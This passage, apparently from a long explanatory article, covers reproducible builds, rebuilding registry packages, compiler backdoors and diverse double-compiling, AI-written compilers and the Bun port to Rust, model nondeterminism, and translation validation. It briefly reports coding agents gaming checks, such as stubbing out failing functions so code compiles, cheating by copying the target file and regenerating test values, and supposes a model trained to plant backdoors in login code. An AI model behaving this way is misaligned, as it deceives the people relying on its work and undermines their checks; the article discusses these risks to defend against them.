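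Many improvements in reproducibility seem to happen by accident. In 93 of 100 randomly chosen fixes, the developers didn't mention reproducibility, and 76 of the fixes were routine package updates. Developers were more deliberate about the changes that repaired the most packages, discussing reproducibility in 8 of the top 15.

Since May 2026, Debian, a Linux distribution, has automatically blocked new packages from "testing", the staging area for its next release, if a rebuild doesn't match. It also blocks updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible, according to Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026). The rule as announced doesn't remove older packages that have never been reproducible. Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* gives a reproducibility rate of over 98% on every processor type at the time, with 23,728 packages reproduced.

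The 98% comes from the easier of Debian's two tests. In a follow-up message, *Re: bits from the release team*, Paul Gevers (2026) distinguishes a stress test from a service that tries to reproduce the files Debian actually distributes. The service uses a .buildinfo file that records the original build environment. A package that stores its build directory can pass this test if the rebuild uses the same directory. Gevers argues that this test matters more to users because it covers the programs they install. He is right when the goal is to detect tampering, but the stress test is a better indication of whether the package will still be reproducible when something changes. Maintainers who can't fix a mismatch can ask for an exception.

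Old releases can become impossible to check. Reproducible Builds reports on a study of F-Droid, a collection of open-source Android apps, that tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that had been reproducible when F-Droid published them. Only 83% still built, and 94% of those matched, so about 78% of the total were still reproducible. Missing dependencies caused 76% of the failed builds. Keeping a copy of every input therefore matters as much for later checks as removing timestamps.

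### Checking packages that their maintainers build

Debian and Nix build packages on their own servers and record how they built them. On Crates.io (Rust), npm (JavaScript), PyPI (Python) and RubyGems (Ruby), maintainers build the packages themselves and upload them. Anyone rebuilding one of these packages first has to find out which source version, tools and commands produced it.

Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, measured how often this is possible without human help. They took the latest release, as of May 2026, of 34,005 packages from the four registries. They wrote a program, AVP, that uses only information an outsider can get from the registry and the linked source code. They defined four levels of match.

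| Level | What must match |
|---|---|
| L1, byte-identical | Every bit of the artifact |
| L2, content-identical | Every file inside it, ignoring archive details such as timestamps, file order and compression |
| L3, code-identical | Everything except known differences in non-executable content, such as documentation and generated metadata |
| L4, equivalent behaviour | What the program does, even if the code differs |

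They didn't test for L4, because no analysis can reliably establish it for arbitrary programs. They counted a package as verified if it reached any of the other three levels.

AVP looks for the source revision in the package's provenance or in data inside the package. If the revision is in neither place, AVP looks for a version label in the source history, then for a change near the upload date that mentions the version. If those searches also fail, it uses the last revision before the upload. Once it has a revision, it builds the package with the registry's standard commands.

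The first column of figures below covers all the packages. The others cover only packages without provenance, and the last is the product of the two before it.

| Registry | Rebuilt, all packages | Rebuilt, no provenance | Verified, of those rebuilt | Verified, of all without provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crates.io | 83.4% | 74.7% | 87.4% | 65% |
| npm | 61.6% | 50.9% | 52.9% | 27% |
| PyPI | 74.4% | 49.1% | 64.6% | 32% |
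| RubyGems | 74.9% | 70.9% | 79.4% | 56% |

When AVP built each package twice, the two results were byte-identical for 93% to 100% of packages, depending on the registry. Most mismatches with the published package therefore came from missing or wrong information about the original build, rather than from random variation between builds.

A better rebuilding program might verify more packages, so in that respect these rates are lower bounds. But the sample left out packages with no valid link to their source. These make up 14.7% to 42.4% of packages, depending on the registry, and cannot be checked this way. The high rate for Crates.io covers only source code, because Rust packages there are source archives that users compile themselves. A match confirms that the archive corresponds to the public source but does not verify a compiled program. On PyPI, packages that include compiled code were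 verified far less often than pure Python ones.

### Why recorded provenance helps so little

Packages with provenance did much better. On npm, AVP rebuilt 72.4% of them, compared with 50.9%, and 73.2% of the rebuilt packages matched, compared with 52.9%. Provenance may not explain the difference, because projects that record it may also be more careful in other ways.

To separate the two effects, Solarin and colleagues reran AVP on the same packages without their provenance, so that it had to guess the source revision. Using the provenance raised the share of verified packages by only 0.8 percentage points on Crates.io, 1.5 on npm and 3.6 on PyPI, and lowered it by 0.9 on RubyGems. Even with guessed revisions, the share verified was 16.5 to 39.9 points higher for packages with provenance than for the others. Most of their advantage therefore comes from how these projects build and release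 software.

One reason is that guessing often works. Another is that the provenance record may list the wrong revision. For example, an automated release may start from one revision, change the version number, save that as a new revision and publish it, while the record lists the original revision. The record also leaves out many of the tool versions and extra steps that a rebuilder needs.

Guessing a release's source from its version label can also fail. According to Reproducible Builds, the developers of VCAligner, a tool that matches a release to its source by content, found that version labels worked for 85% of 2,984 PyPI packages. The rest would have required checking over 10.3 million revisions in total, which VCAligner reduced to under 65,000.

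### Diagnosing mismatches with a coding agent

Solarin and colleagues also investigated why rebuilt packages differed. Two of the researchers examined 48 mismatches by hand, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each, and wrote a guide to the causes they found. They then gave another 134 packages to a coding agent.

The agent had to test each explanation. If it suspected that the compiler version was wrong, it changed the version in the rebuild environment, built the package again and checked whether the result reached a higher level of match. A second agent reviewed each classification. Doing this work by hand for the 134 packages would have taken one person roughly 70 to 130 hours.

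The agents identified 185 causes. The most common, with 47 cases, was a different version of a build tool or dependency. The maintainer of one Python package had used Cython compiler 3.2.3, but the project hadn't pinned that version, so the rebuild used 3.2.6 and generated different C code. In 38 cases, the automated release process had changed the source before building, and in 28 it had created files that the standard commands don't produce. Those three causes made up 61% of the total. Timestamps accounted for only 18 cases and different packaging directories for 14.

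Testing each explanation makes these results more credible than an agent's opinion and makes the second agent's approval less important. But a better match after changing the compiler version shows only that the version contributed to the mismatch, and other causes may remain. All the packages had provenance, so the proportions may differ for packages without it.

Repeating a project's whole release process rarely removes the need for a diagnosis. Solarin and colleagues tried this for 210 packages and improved the outcome for five. Only one of those went from a mismatch to an exact match, because the release process pinned a tool version that AVP had inferred incorrectly. Even among packages that AVP reproduced easily, about nine in ten failed to build this way.

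Research on agents that repair builds seems to have focused on builds that fail, which is a different problem from reproducibility. *Can Language Models Go Beyond Coding?* (2025) tests models that repair package builds for another processor type by repeatedly diagnosing, editing and rebuilding. *EvidenT* (2026) also repairs packages in repeated steps, and *RELAY* (2026) combines agents with reusable rules to restore old builds. *Vibenix* (2026) describes an agent that packages software for Nix, which is difficult because many projects rely on parts of their environment without declaring them.

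The same loop could fix timestamps and file order, but the agent would need a different test of success, because a build can finish without an error and still not be reproducible. The agent would have to build the package several times under different conditions and compare the results. If the only goal is to match the published file, an agent could cheat by making the build script copy that file. The rebuild environment should therefore have no copy of the file and no network access, and a person should review the agent's changes.

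### OSS Rebuild and weaker forms of matching

Google announced OSS Rebuild in July 2025. It works out build instructions for popular packages from Crates.io, npm and PyPI, rebuilds them in a hermetic environment and publishes signed statements of the results. When the automatic method fails, people handle some packages manually. Before comparing two files, OSS Rebuild uses programs called stabilisers to remove known harmless differences, such as timestamps and the order of files in an archive.

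Solarin and colleagues compared OSS Rebuild with AVP on 600 packages. AVP verified 331 (55%) and OSS Rebuild 158 (26%). OSS Rebuild didn't yet support half of the packages, which put it at a disadvantage. On the 300 it did support, AVP still verified 191 and OSS Rebuild 99. OSS Rebuild did better only on the supported npm packages, verifying 46% against AVP's 39%, because its instructions cover JavaScript that a project has bundled or converted before release. Solarin and colleagues developed AVP and ran both systems themselves, and they acknowledge that OSS Rebuild may do better with more configuration or expertise.

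Dietrich, White and colleagues (*No Snake Oil*, 2026) tried to rebuild 10,449 pure Python releases with OSS Rebuild and another tool, macaron. OSS Rebuild produced a package for 56.5% of them and macaron for 68.0%. OSS Rebuild gave up on 343 releases because of trivial differences in how a package's name was written, mostly in capital letters or dashes. Only 19.1% of the packages OSS Rebuild produced and 15.4% of macaron's were byte-identical to the published ones.

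Dietrich and White wrote AVP, a program that accepts differences covered by explicit rules. Among rebuilds from the same source, it established a match for 78.9% of OSS Rebuild's packages and 60.2% of macaron's. Rebuilding thus becomes useful for many packages that would otherwise fail. Anyone can compare two digests, but with AVP users have to trust the rules as well as the rebuilders, because a mistaken rule could hide an attack. For example, AVP allows differences in METADATA, a file that also lists a Python package's dependencies, so a rule that ignored too much could miss a harmful dependency.

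Malka and colleagues doubt that a weaker standard is necessary, because Nixpkgs shows that exact matches are possible at large scale. Their argument is convincing for collections that control their own builds, but it doesn't yet help npm users, because the information needed for an exact match often no longer exists. For now, it seems best to report the level of match and let users decide what to accept, while registries start recording tool versions and build steps.

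### What rebuilding costs

Rebuilding packages takes a moderate amount of computing. The 709,816 Nix builds took 14,296 hours, or about 73 seconds each, although the researchers downloaded prebuilt dependencies. The Python experiment by Dietrich and White took about 24 days on one Mac and used 1.8 terabytes of storage. A registry could manage this for new releases, but rebuilding every old version would take much more computing.

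Finding and fixing the causes of unreproducible builds takes skill. In July 2026, the Reproducible Builds project listed 22 patches for Debian packages from two contributors. Each fix helps everyone who uses the package, but updates can undo it, so a project has to keep testing even after most of its packages are reproducible. Malka and colleagues found that between versions of Nixpkgs about four months apart, an average of 0.60% of packages stopped being reproducible, and only about 80% of new packages were reproducible when added.

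Rebuilding also takes time, so someone who installs a release in its first hour may do so before any rebuilder has finished. The check then reveals an attack only after the release is installed. Waiting for the results avoids this but delays urgent security fixes.

### Checking before installation

Malka and colleagues list three things users need to benefit from reproducible builds: signed results from independent builders, stores of finished packages so that users don't have to compile everything, and package managers that check each package against the signed results before installing it. In 2025, they found that almost none of this existed.

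Lila collects build results from people who build Nix packages. After a build, it signs the digests of the build recipe and the finished files and sends them to a server. *Lila* (Malka and Engelen, 2026) reports that the tool had collected more than 150,000 results and that the Nix community was gradually introducing it. People who already build packages can contribute results with little extra effort. However, everyone still relies on one central server to collect and publish the results. The server can't forge another builder's signature, but it could withhold a result that reveals an attack.

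The developer kpcyrd released an experimental tool for Debian that checks packages during installation (*repro-threshold v0.1.0 released*, 2025). The user chooses which rebuilders to trust and how many of them must confirm each package. Without that choice, an attacker could set up a hundred rebuilders and outvote the honest ones. In June 2026, Reproducible Builds described a demonstration that queries two rebuilders and installs a program only if it and all its dependencies pass.

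That last condition is hard to meet. Suppose a program has 30 dependencies and each of the 31 packages has a 98% chance of being reproducible, independently of the others. The chance that all 31 are reproducible is then only 53% (0.98^31), and it would be 11% if each package's chance were 93%. Real packages aren't independent, and the basic ones that most programs need tend to be more reproducible. In June, kpcyrd noticed that every package in a standard container image of Debian's development version had become reproducible. A small server built from such packages could enforce the rule today, but a typical desktop would probably still need exceptions.

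Some Android users can already apply a similar rule. In June, two-thirds of the apps in IzzyOnDroid, another collection, had reproducible builds, and users can set a client called Neo Store to show only those apps.

The maintainer of the date library can start without any of these services. The developers of DevGuard, a security tool, build their container images on both GitHub and a German government platform and compare the digests, according to Reproducible Builds. An attacker who controls only one of the platforms can't change a release without causing a mismatch. The project has to run a second build for each release, and the two builds must not share a cache, or the second could reuse tampered files from the first.

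## Compilers that cannot be taken on trust, and AI systems used as compilers

Building the date library on two platforms doesn't reveal tampering if both use the same subverted compiler. The compiler turns clean source into the same tampered library on both platforms, so the digests match, and every rebuilder who uses that compiler gets the same digest.

Reading the compiler's source code may not reveal the problem either, a point the programmer Ken Thompson made famous in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Developers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so they must compile each new version with an older binary of the same compiler. An attacker can alter that binary to insert a backdoor when it compiles the login program, and to copy both alterations into the new binary when it compiles the compiler. The attack then passes from version to version without appearing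 in the compiler's source.

*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) traces the attack to Paul Karger and Roger Schell, who described it in 1974 after examining the security of the Multics operating system. The attack is somewhat fragile, because a change to the compiler's source can stop the hidden code from recognising it, and the next build is then clean. But an attacker can include several ways of recognising each program. If the hidden code malfunctions, developers may mistake the fault for an ordinary compiler bug and work around it.

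### Diverse double-compiling

Henry Spencer suggested a test for this attack in a short post in 1998. Wheeler developed it into a method with a formal proof and named it diverse double-compiling. The method needs a second compiler with a different origin.

Let A be the suspect compiler binary, s its published source code and T the second compiler. Write c(s, T) for the program that T produces from s. In the simplest case, A's developers built A with an earlier build of the same source, and the test has three steps:

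1. Build the source with the second compiler: stage 1 = c(s, T).
2. Build the same source again with the result: stage 2 = c(s, stage 1).
3. Compare stage 2 with A, bit for bit.

Stage 1 will differ from A because T generates machine code differently. But both are translations of the same source, so they should behave alike. For example, two C compilers will produce different binaries from a program that prints the result of 2 + 2, but both binaries will print 4. Stage 1 and A are themselves compilers, so behaving alike means they should produce identical files when they compile s. If A is clean, that file is A itself. If A contains hidden code that isn't in s, stage 2 won't contain it, and the comparison will fail.

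If an older version of A or some other compiler built A, T compiles that compiler's source in step 1, and the resulting compiler compiles s in step 2.

Wheeler recommends checking first that the original process still produces A. Often it doesn't, because the project hasn't recorded every input. Passing this check alone doesn't show that the compiler is trustworthy, since a subverted compiler also reproduces itself.

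A match shows that A corresponds to its source only under certain assumptions. T must contain no hidden code that affects the test, though it can be slow or even malicious in other ways. It must handle the language as s uses it, including any non-standard extensions. The compiler that s describes must be deterministic. The tester also has to trust the machine, the comparison program and the copies of the source. An attacker could still hide malicious code outside the compiler, in the operating system or in the assembler, which turns a compiler's text output into machine code.

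Even if all the assumptions hold, someone still has to check the source for malicious code. That is far easier than checking machine code.

Wheeler tried the method on a small C compiler called tcc, two small Lisp compilers (one of them deliberately corrupted) and GCC, the large C compiler that builds much of Linux. GCC took many failed attempts because of mundane problems, such as the directory for the results and an outdated way of calling a small text tool. Anyone testing a large compiler this way should therefore expect mismatches with harmless causes before a meaningful one.

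The test reduces the risk from a shared compiler. In the invented example from the previous section, three builders with one shared component faced a 1.01% risk, almost all of it from that component. Suppose the component is the compiler, and someone tests it with a second compiler that the attacker has an independent 1% chance of controlling. The attacker now has to control both compilers. The probability of that is 0.01%, so the total risk falls to about 0.02%.

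### Bootstrappable builds

Another approach is to stop depending on old compiler binaries. A build is bootstrappable if it builds every compiler it uses from source, starting from a seed binary small enough for a person to inspect. The seed builds a slightly more capable tool, which builds a better one, and so on up to a full compiler. In 2022, the package manager Guix became able to start from a 357-byte binary.

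Old compilers serve as steps towards building newer ones. For example, tcc can compile GCC up to version 4.7, and that version can compile newer ones. Someone has to find out which version can build which, keep the old ones working and adapt them to new processors, and the whole chain can take a very long time to run. Some tools have no obvious starting point. The build tool Gradle depends on the Kotlin language, and compiling Kotlin requires both Kotlin and Gradle.

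Diverse double-compiling checks a compiler that people already use, while bootstrapping replaces it with one that has a known history. Both still require trust in the processor and in the operating system that runs the first steps. Bootstrapping also moves much of the trust to the source code of the intermediate tools, which is readable but long.

### A compiler written by AI agents

AI can write a compiler without running during the build. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a C compiler that 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in early 2026. The finished compiler is ordinary software that follows fixed rules people can read, and a build can pin it by its digest like any other tool.

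Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, asked for a compiler that was compatible with GCC, could build the Linux kernel and supported several types of processor. He specified some of the design, such as an intermediate form of the program that several optimisation steps could work on, and left the rest to the agents. Each agent ran in its own container with a copy of the code and no internet access. An agent claimed a task by writing a small file, so that no other agent took it, and merged its work when it finished. After two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents had written 100,000 lines of Rust for just under $20,000.

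The compiler passes 99% of the tests in most standard suites, including a demanding one from GCC. It builds a working Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors, as well as programs such as the SQLite database.

Compiling the Linux kernel was hard to divide among the 16 agents because it is one large task, and they all kept running into the same bug. Carlini solved this with a script that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the new compiler had mishandled something in that selection, and the script narrowed down the fault by recompiling some of those files with GCC. The agents could then fix different bugs at the same time. Some faults appeared only when the new compiler compiled both files in a particular pair, so the agents had to search for such pairs too.

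The compiler isn't ready to replace GCC. The code it produces runs more slowly than GCC's does with all optimisation turned off, and it can't build every project. Its own assembler and linker were still unreliable, so the demonstration used GCC's. It also calls GCC for the part of Linux that starts up an x86 machine, because its own version exceeded 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. New features often broke old ones, and Carlini concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do. Several newer models have appeared since.

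Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler toolkit, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026). Expert review matters because a mistake in a compiler can put a fault into every program it compiles. The call to GCC is another reason to build hermetically. If the build declares only the new compiler, it fails at that call, so nobody wrongly believes they have built Linux without GCC.

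A compiler like this could be useful as the second compiler in Wheeler's test. It wouldn't need to be fast, and a bug in it would probably cause a mismatch rather than a false match. If independent compilers cost $20,000 each, testers could have several. But it would need its own working assembler and linker, or the test would still rely on parts of the suspect toolchain. It would also have to compile the suspect compiler's source, so it couldn't be used to test recent versions of GCC, which are written in C++.

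### Translating Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser and includes a package manager and a test runner. Its developers wrote it in Zig, a language that leaves memory management to the programmer, and it had crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause them. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translated all 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. At normal prices, the work would have cost about $165,000. Sumner, Bun's creator, estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

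The aim was a mechanical translation that kept the structure of the original, so people could compare the two versions side by side. Sumner and the model first wrote a guide that matched patterns in Zig to patterns in Rust. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, information that Rust requires and Zig doesn't record. After a trial with three files, about 64 agents at a time translated the rest. The first complete version had around 16,000 compiler errors, which the agents used as a task list.

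For each change, one agent wrote the code and at least two others reviewed it for faults. The reviewers saw the change but none of the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. They caught errors that the Rust compiler had accepted, such as code that would have freed the same memory twice. They also had to catch shortcuts, because some agents tasked with making everything compile replaced the failing functions with empty ones. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

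The main check was Bun's existing test suite, which is written in TypeScript and so could test either version without changes. On Debian, it ran 60,624 tests containing almost 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the new version after every test had passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that the tests were really running. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test.

The translation still introduced 19 known regressions, which the team has fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. The table shows four of the 19.

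| Cause | Effect |
|---|---|
| In Zig, the code inside an assertion always runs, but Rust drops it from release builds if the assertion is for debugging only | An update step disappeared, and live reloading broke in some web projects |
| The Zig code ignored a leftover byte at the end of some text, but the Rust equivalent treated it as a fatal error | Bun crashed on that text |
| An agent left a temporary table size of 64 where the original had 2,048 | Bun ran out of room for file names in large projects |
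| Zig handled colour codes before inserting the text, but the Rust version did so afterwards | A stray letter appeared after package names |

Testing a debug build could not have revealed the first of these faults, because the debug build still contained the missing step. Tests of a translation should therefore run on the same build that users will install. The smaller table also exposed an indexing error that the agents had copied from the Zig code, since a faithful translation preserves existing bugs.

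After the merge, the team began feeding random input to Bun's parsers around the clock. By July, 100 billion runs had led to about 15 more fixes. The new version also fixed 128 bugs from the previous one. Anthropic has shipped it inside Claude Code since June 17, and Willison (2026) found its version number in his own copy. Such wide use without obvious trouble is encouraging, but the agents that wrote and reviewed the code were the same model, so they may share blind spots. Few projects also have so many tests. The date library might have a few hundred, and a port that passed them all could still give wrong results for Sydney.

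### Models that produce machine code

A model can also compile C into assembly, the readable form of machine code, itself. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploring the Feasibility of End-to-End Large Language Model as a Compiler* with 20 short C programs for tasks such as matrix multiplication and image rotation. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced correct assembly in 27.85% of attempts for x86 processors, 32.30% for RISC-V and 35.02% for ARM. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the simpler instructions of ARM and RISC-V are easier for a model.

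Most failures were obvious. Across four models, the most common error was an invalid instruction (7,269 cases), which stops the assembler. In another 622 cases, the program ran normally but gave a wrong answer, which is more dangerous because nothing draws attention to it.

These were models from 2024, and the method may matter as much as the model. The LEGO-Compiler system translates programs in steps, checks the intermediate results and repairs errors. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey, reports that it exceeded 99% accuracy on three types of processor for code without optimisation. The survey still calls the approach preliminary because it doesn't outperform existing compilers, which are also faster, cheaper and predictable.

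The case for using models is stronger in optimisation, where they can start from a correct program and look for a faster one. *SuperCoder* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on assembly that GCC had already optimised at its highest standard setting. Claude Opus 4 was the strongest of them, and its rewrites passed all the tests for 51.5% of the 200 test programs. A much smaller model trained for this task reached 95.0%, and its programs ran 1.46 times as fast on average. That average uses the original program wherever a rewrite failed, as a real system would. The weakness is that passing the tests was the only check on correctness, and the tests exercised 87.3% of the branches in the code.

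Researchers are also using models to translate machine code back into source code. *Faultless* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 preserved a function's behaviour in more than 70% of cases, according to an automatic equivalence check. This could eventually help reviewers inspect a binary that has no trustworthy source, though at that success rate they would have to verify every function.

### Why a model's output varies

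The methods in the previous section can make an ordinary compiler deterministic. A model's output can differ between runs even with the temperature set to zero, including when the model writes code, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses the next token, the unit of text it produces, and at zero it always chooses the token with the highest score.

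The cause is rounding. Computers store decimal numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change the last digits of the result. In standard double precision:

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

A model adds up a huge number of values for each token. To save time, a server processes requests from several users in one batch, and the size of the batch may affect the order in which it adds the values. A different order changes the tokens' scores very slightly. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model picks, and because each token depends on those before it, the rest of the program may come out differently. Users can't control this, since the batch size depends on how many other people are using the service.

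Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argues that a language model can give different outputs for the same input mainly because the load on the server changes. Engineers often blamed the timing of parallel calculations. According to the paper, as quoted by Willison (2025), the problem affects ordinary processors as well as the graphics chips that run most models.

The lab solved this by writing calculation routines that add values in the same order whatever the batch size. They gave identical output in 1,000 runs of a small model but reduced the number of tokens the server produced per second by about 61.5%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). Another team later cut this slowdown to about 34%.

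One user's request for repeatable output can slow down every request in the batch. In an 11-request test in *LLM-42* (2026), making one request deterministic cut total throughput from 931 to about 415 tokens a second. LLM-42 avoids this by generating text at full speed, then checking the requests that need determinism and redoing any part that differs. *CoRun* (2026) pads the batches so that the calculations keep the same shape, and reports 15% to 324% more output than the batch-independent routines. The slowdown is shrinking, and it would hardly matter for one translation of the date library, but it does matter to a company that serves millions of requests.

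Even a deterministic server can repeat a result only if everything else stays the same, including the model's weights, the server software, the prompt and the output of any tools the model used. Someone who wants to check a release in five years may find that the company no longer offers the model.

### Storing the output as source

The practical solution is to run the model once and keep what it produces. The maintainer saves the translated code in the repository, and the build reads the saved file, fixed by its digest, without contacting the model:

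artifact = f(saved output, dependencies, toolchain, environment, instructions)

This build can be hermetic and reproducible. If the build called a hosted model each time, it would need network access and depend on an input that nobody can pin.

A rebuilder can now confirm that the library came from the saved code, but not that the saved code came from the original program or from a particular model. In this respect, a port like Bun's is much like code from a human programmer, whose thinking nobody can repeat. But the Rust code is now the source that people read and edit.

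Generated assembly is more awkward because people keep editing the C. If the maintainer corrects a time-zone rule in the C code and forgets to regenerate the assembly, the build will reproduce the old error. Storing a digest of the C file with the assembly would let the build stop when the C file no longer matches the digest. Someone would then have to regenerate the assembly and check it again.

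A subverted model would be harder to detect than a subverted compiler. Suppose someone trained a model to insert a weakness whenever it translates login code. Diverse double-compiling can't expose this, because the model's behaviour comes from its weights, and there is no source code for a second compiler to build. Comparing the code from two models wouldn't help either, because models write different code even when neither has been subverted, so the check has to compare what the programs do.

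### Tests, comparison and proof

Suppose an agent has ported the date library from C to Rust. The maintainer has several ways to gather evidence that the two versions behave alike.

| Method | How it works | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Run the new version and compare its answers with known correct ones | Those that someone wrote down |
| Differential testing | Run both versions on the same inputs and compare their answers | As many as there is time to run |
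| Bounded translation validation | Ask a solver to find an input on which the new version is wrong | All, within limits on loops and number sizes |
| Equivalence proof | Write a mathematical proof and have a small program check it | All |

Tests are weakest when the agent's goal is to pass them. Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, cite an audit which found that 39.5% of the graphics-chip programs accepted by an automatic optimisation system were incorrect. In another project, a sixfold speed-up came from a program that regenerated the test values instead of storing them. Hiding the tests from the agent makes them harder to exploit, but they still don't cover cases that nobody thought of.

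Differential testing compares a new version's output with the old version's, so it needs no separate list of correct answers. It also works without source code. *AsmEvo* (2026) describes agents that optimise programs for AMD graphics chips when only the binary is available, and it compares each new version with that binary before measuring its speed.

How much differential testing proves depends on how rare the fault is. If the two versions disagree on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n random inputs all miss the fault is

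(1 − p)^n

Suppose the Rust version is wrong for one hour a year, when Sydney's clocks change. Then p is 1/8,760. A run of 10,000 random times misses the fault 32% of the time, and a run of 100,000 misses it about 0.001% of the time. But if hidden code responds to only one 64-bit number, random inputs have no realistic chance of finding it. Fuzzing tools improve the odds by looking for inputs that reach new parts of the code. Passing differential tests is therefore good evidence that a program is free of ordinary mistakes, but only weak evidence that nobody has sabotaged it.

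### Translation validation

Translation validation checks each output of a compiler instead of proving the whole compiler correct. This suits AI well because the check doesn't depend on how the model produced its output. The best-known tool is Alive2, which compares two versions of a function in LLVM's intermediate language, a form of code between source and machine code that many compilers share. A solver searches for an input on which the new version behaves in a way the original doesn't allow.

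The rules don't require complete equality. In C, the result of some operations is undefined, such as adding 1 to the largest possible signed integer, and compilers use this freedom to simplify code. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, give the condition, called refinement. For every input:

- If the old version returns a well-defined value, the new one must return the same value and must not introduce undefined behaviour.
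- If the old version returns an ill-defined value, known as poison, the new one may return anything but must not trigger undefined behaviour that affects the whole program.
- If the old version already triggers such behaviour, the new one may do anything.

For example, a compiler may replace the test "x + 1 is greater than x" with "true". The two differ only when x is the largest possible integer, in which case the original test has an ill-defined result.

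A system can let a model suggest any change and accept only those that pass a check. *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* (2026) describes a design in which a model rewrites LLVM code and Alive2 checks each attempt. If the check fails, the model tries again using the error report. A failed attempt takes time but doesn't reach the program.

Alive2 has three main limitations. It can run out of time on complicated code. It checks a rule for one size of number at a time, so a proof for 32-bit integers doesn't cover 64-bit ones. And it follows a loop for only a fixed number of rounds, so it can miss faults in later rounds. In practice, Ye and colleagues report that Alive2 could confirm only 38.2% of the test programs in one project where a model sped up loops.

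Liao and colleagues try to remove these limits with Trivet, which uses a model to write proofs for Lean, a proof-checking system. Trivet breaks the problem into cases, handles the routine ones automatically and gives the model the rest. At the same time, it prompts the model for an input that would show the change is wrong. Lean's small central program checks either answer, so a mistake by the model can't produce a false verdict. Trivet also makes sure that the model hasn't altered the statement it was given to prove.

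Trivet proved all 74 valid changes correct in a set of 148 and refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones. Alive2 confirmed 20 of the 30 valid changes that had no loops and used numbers of a fixed size. But the test cases were individual functions, and Trivet handles only certain kinds of loop, so neither tool can yet validate a whole program the size of Bun.

It matters that the final check is a proof rather than another model's judgment. Ye and colleagues cite a system that combined a bounded checker with a language model as judge and accepted 33.8% of faulty rewrites.

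### Faster programs with proofs

Ye and colleagues asked agents for a faster version f′ of a function f, together with a Lean proof that

f(x) = f′(x) for every x

The existing function defines correct behaviour, so nobody has to write a separate specification. Agents succeeded on 156 of 189 small functions. The median speed-up was only 1.12 times, but a few functions became thousands of times faster when the agent found a better algorithm.

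Few real programs are written in Lean, so the researchers also had agents translate 17 applications into Lean from C, C++, Go and Rust. The agents then produced 92 faster functions with proofs. These sped up 47 of 51 typical uses, and the average speedup across all 51 was 1.12 times. Only 15 of the 92 functions ran faster than their counterparts in the original language. The proofs start from the Lean translation, which was checked against the original program only by differential testing, so an error in the translation would carry over into the faster version despite the proof.

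The method works best for functions that only calculate. Proofs in Lean can't cover the effects of reading a file or calling code in another language unless someone describes those effects first. In the date library, an agent might prove that a faster conversion from text to time gives the same answer as the original for every input, but the code that loads the time-zone tables from disk would still need to be tested.

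## Provenance attestation: signed records of how software was built

Proving that a faster date conversion is correct helps users only if the library they install contains that conversion. They download the library as a file from a registry, which may accept any file uploaded by someone with the right password. Provenance connects the file to its build by recording which platform built it, from which source and with which settings.

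A rebuilder checks the maintainer's claim by repeating the build. With provenance, the user relies on a report from the platform that ran the build. This takes far less computation, but it works only if the platform is trustworthy and nobody else could have written the report.

### A record for the date library

Suppose the maintainer releases the summer time fix as version 1.8.3, and a hosted build platform produces the package. The platform can describe the build in an in-toto statement. The in-toto framework provides a common format for describing the steps of a software supply chain but does not specify what each description must contain. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification, defines the contents of a build record and grades how far users can rely on it.

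The outer part of an in-toto statement identifies the artifact and the type of claim. The inner part, called the predicate, holds the claim. A vulnerability scan could use the same outer structure with a different predicate. The table shows the main fields of the date library's record, with invented values.

| Field | Value for the date library | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| subject | dates-1.8.3, SHA-256 digest 4be1…09 | Identifies the exact artifact |
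| predicateType | SLSA provenance, version 1 | Identifies the type of claim |
| builder.id | The platform's hosted release service | Identifies who ran the build |
| buildType | Run a workflow file from a repository | Explains how to read the parameters |
| externalParameters | Repository example/dates, label v1.8.3, workflow file release.yml | Lists what the person who started the build chose |
| resolvedDependencies | Commit 7c0e…b2; time-zone package 2.1 and compiler image, each with its digest | Lists the files the build fetched |

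The source appears twice, with the label as a parameter and the commit it pointed to as a dependency. The commit identifies the source more reliably, since someone could later move the label.

The list of dependencies may be incomplete because SLSA, even at its highest level, requires only a best effort to record them. It may omit the time-zone package, for example, if a build step downloaded it. Checking whether a release contains a vulnerable component requires a software bill of materials, which lists components in more detail. The recorded commit can also be wrong, as happens with some automated releases. When Solarin and colleagues investigated why rebuilt packages differed from the published ones, 11 of the 185 causes they identified were mismatched source revisions.

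A record belongs to a single file. If version 1.8.3 has separate packages for Linux, macOS and Windows, each package needs its own record.

### Signing without a permanent key

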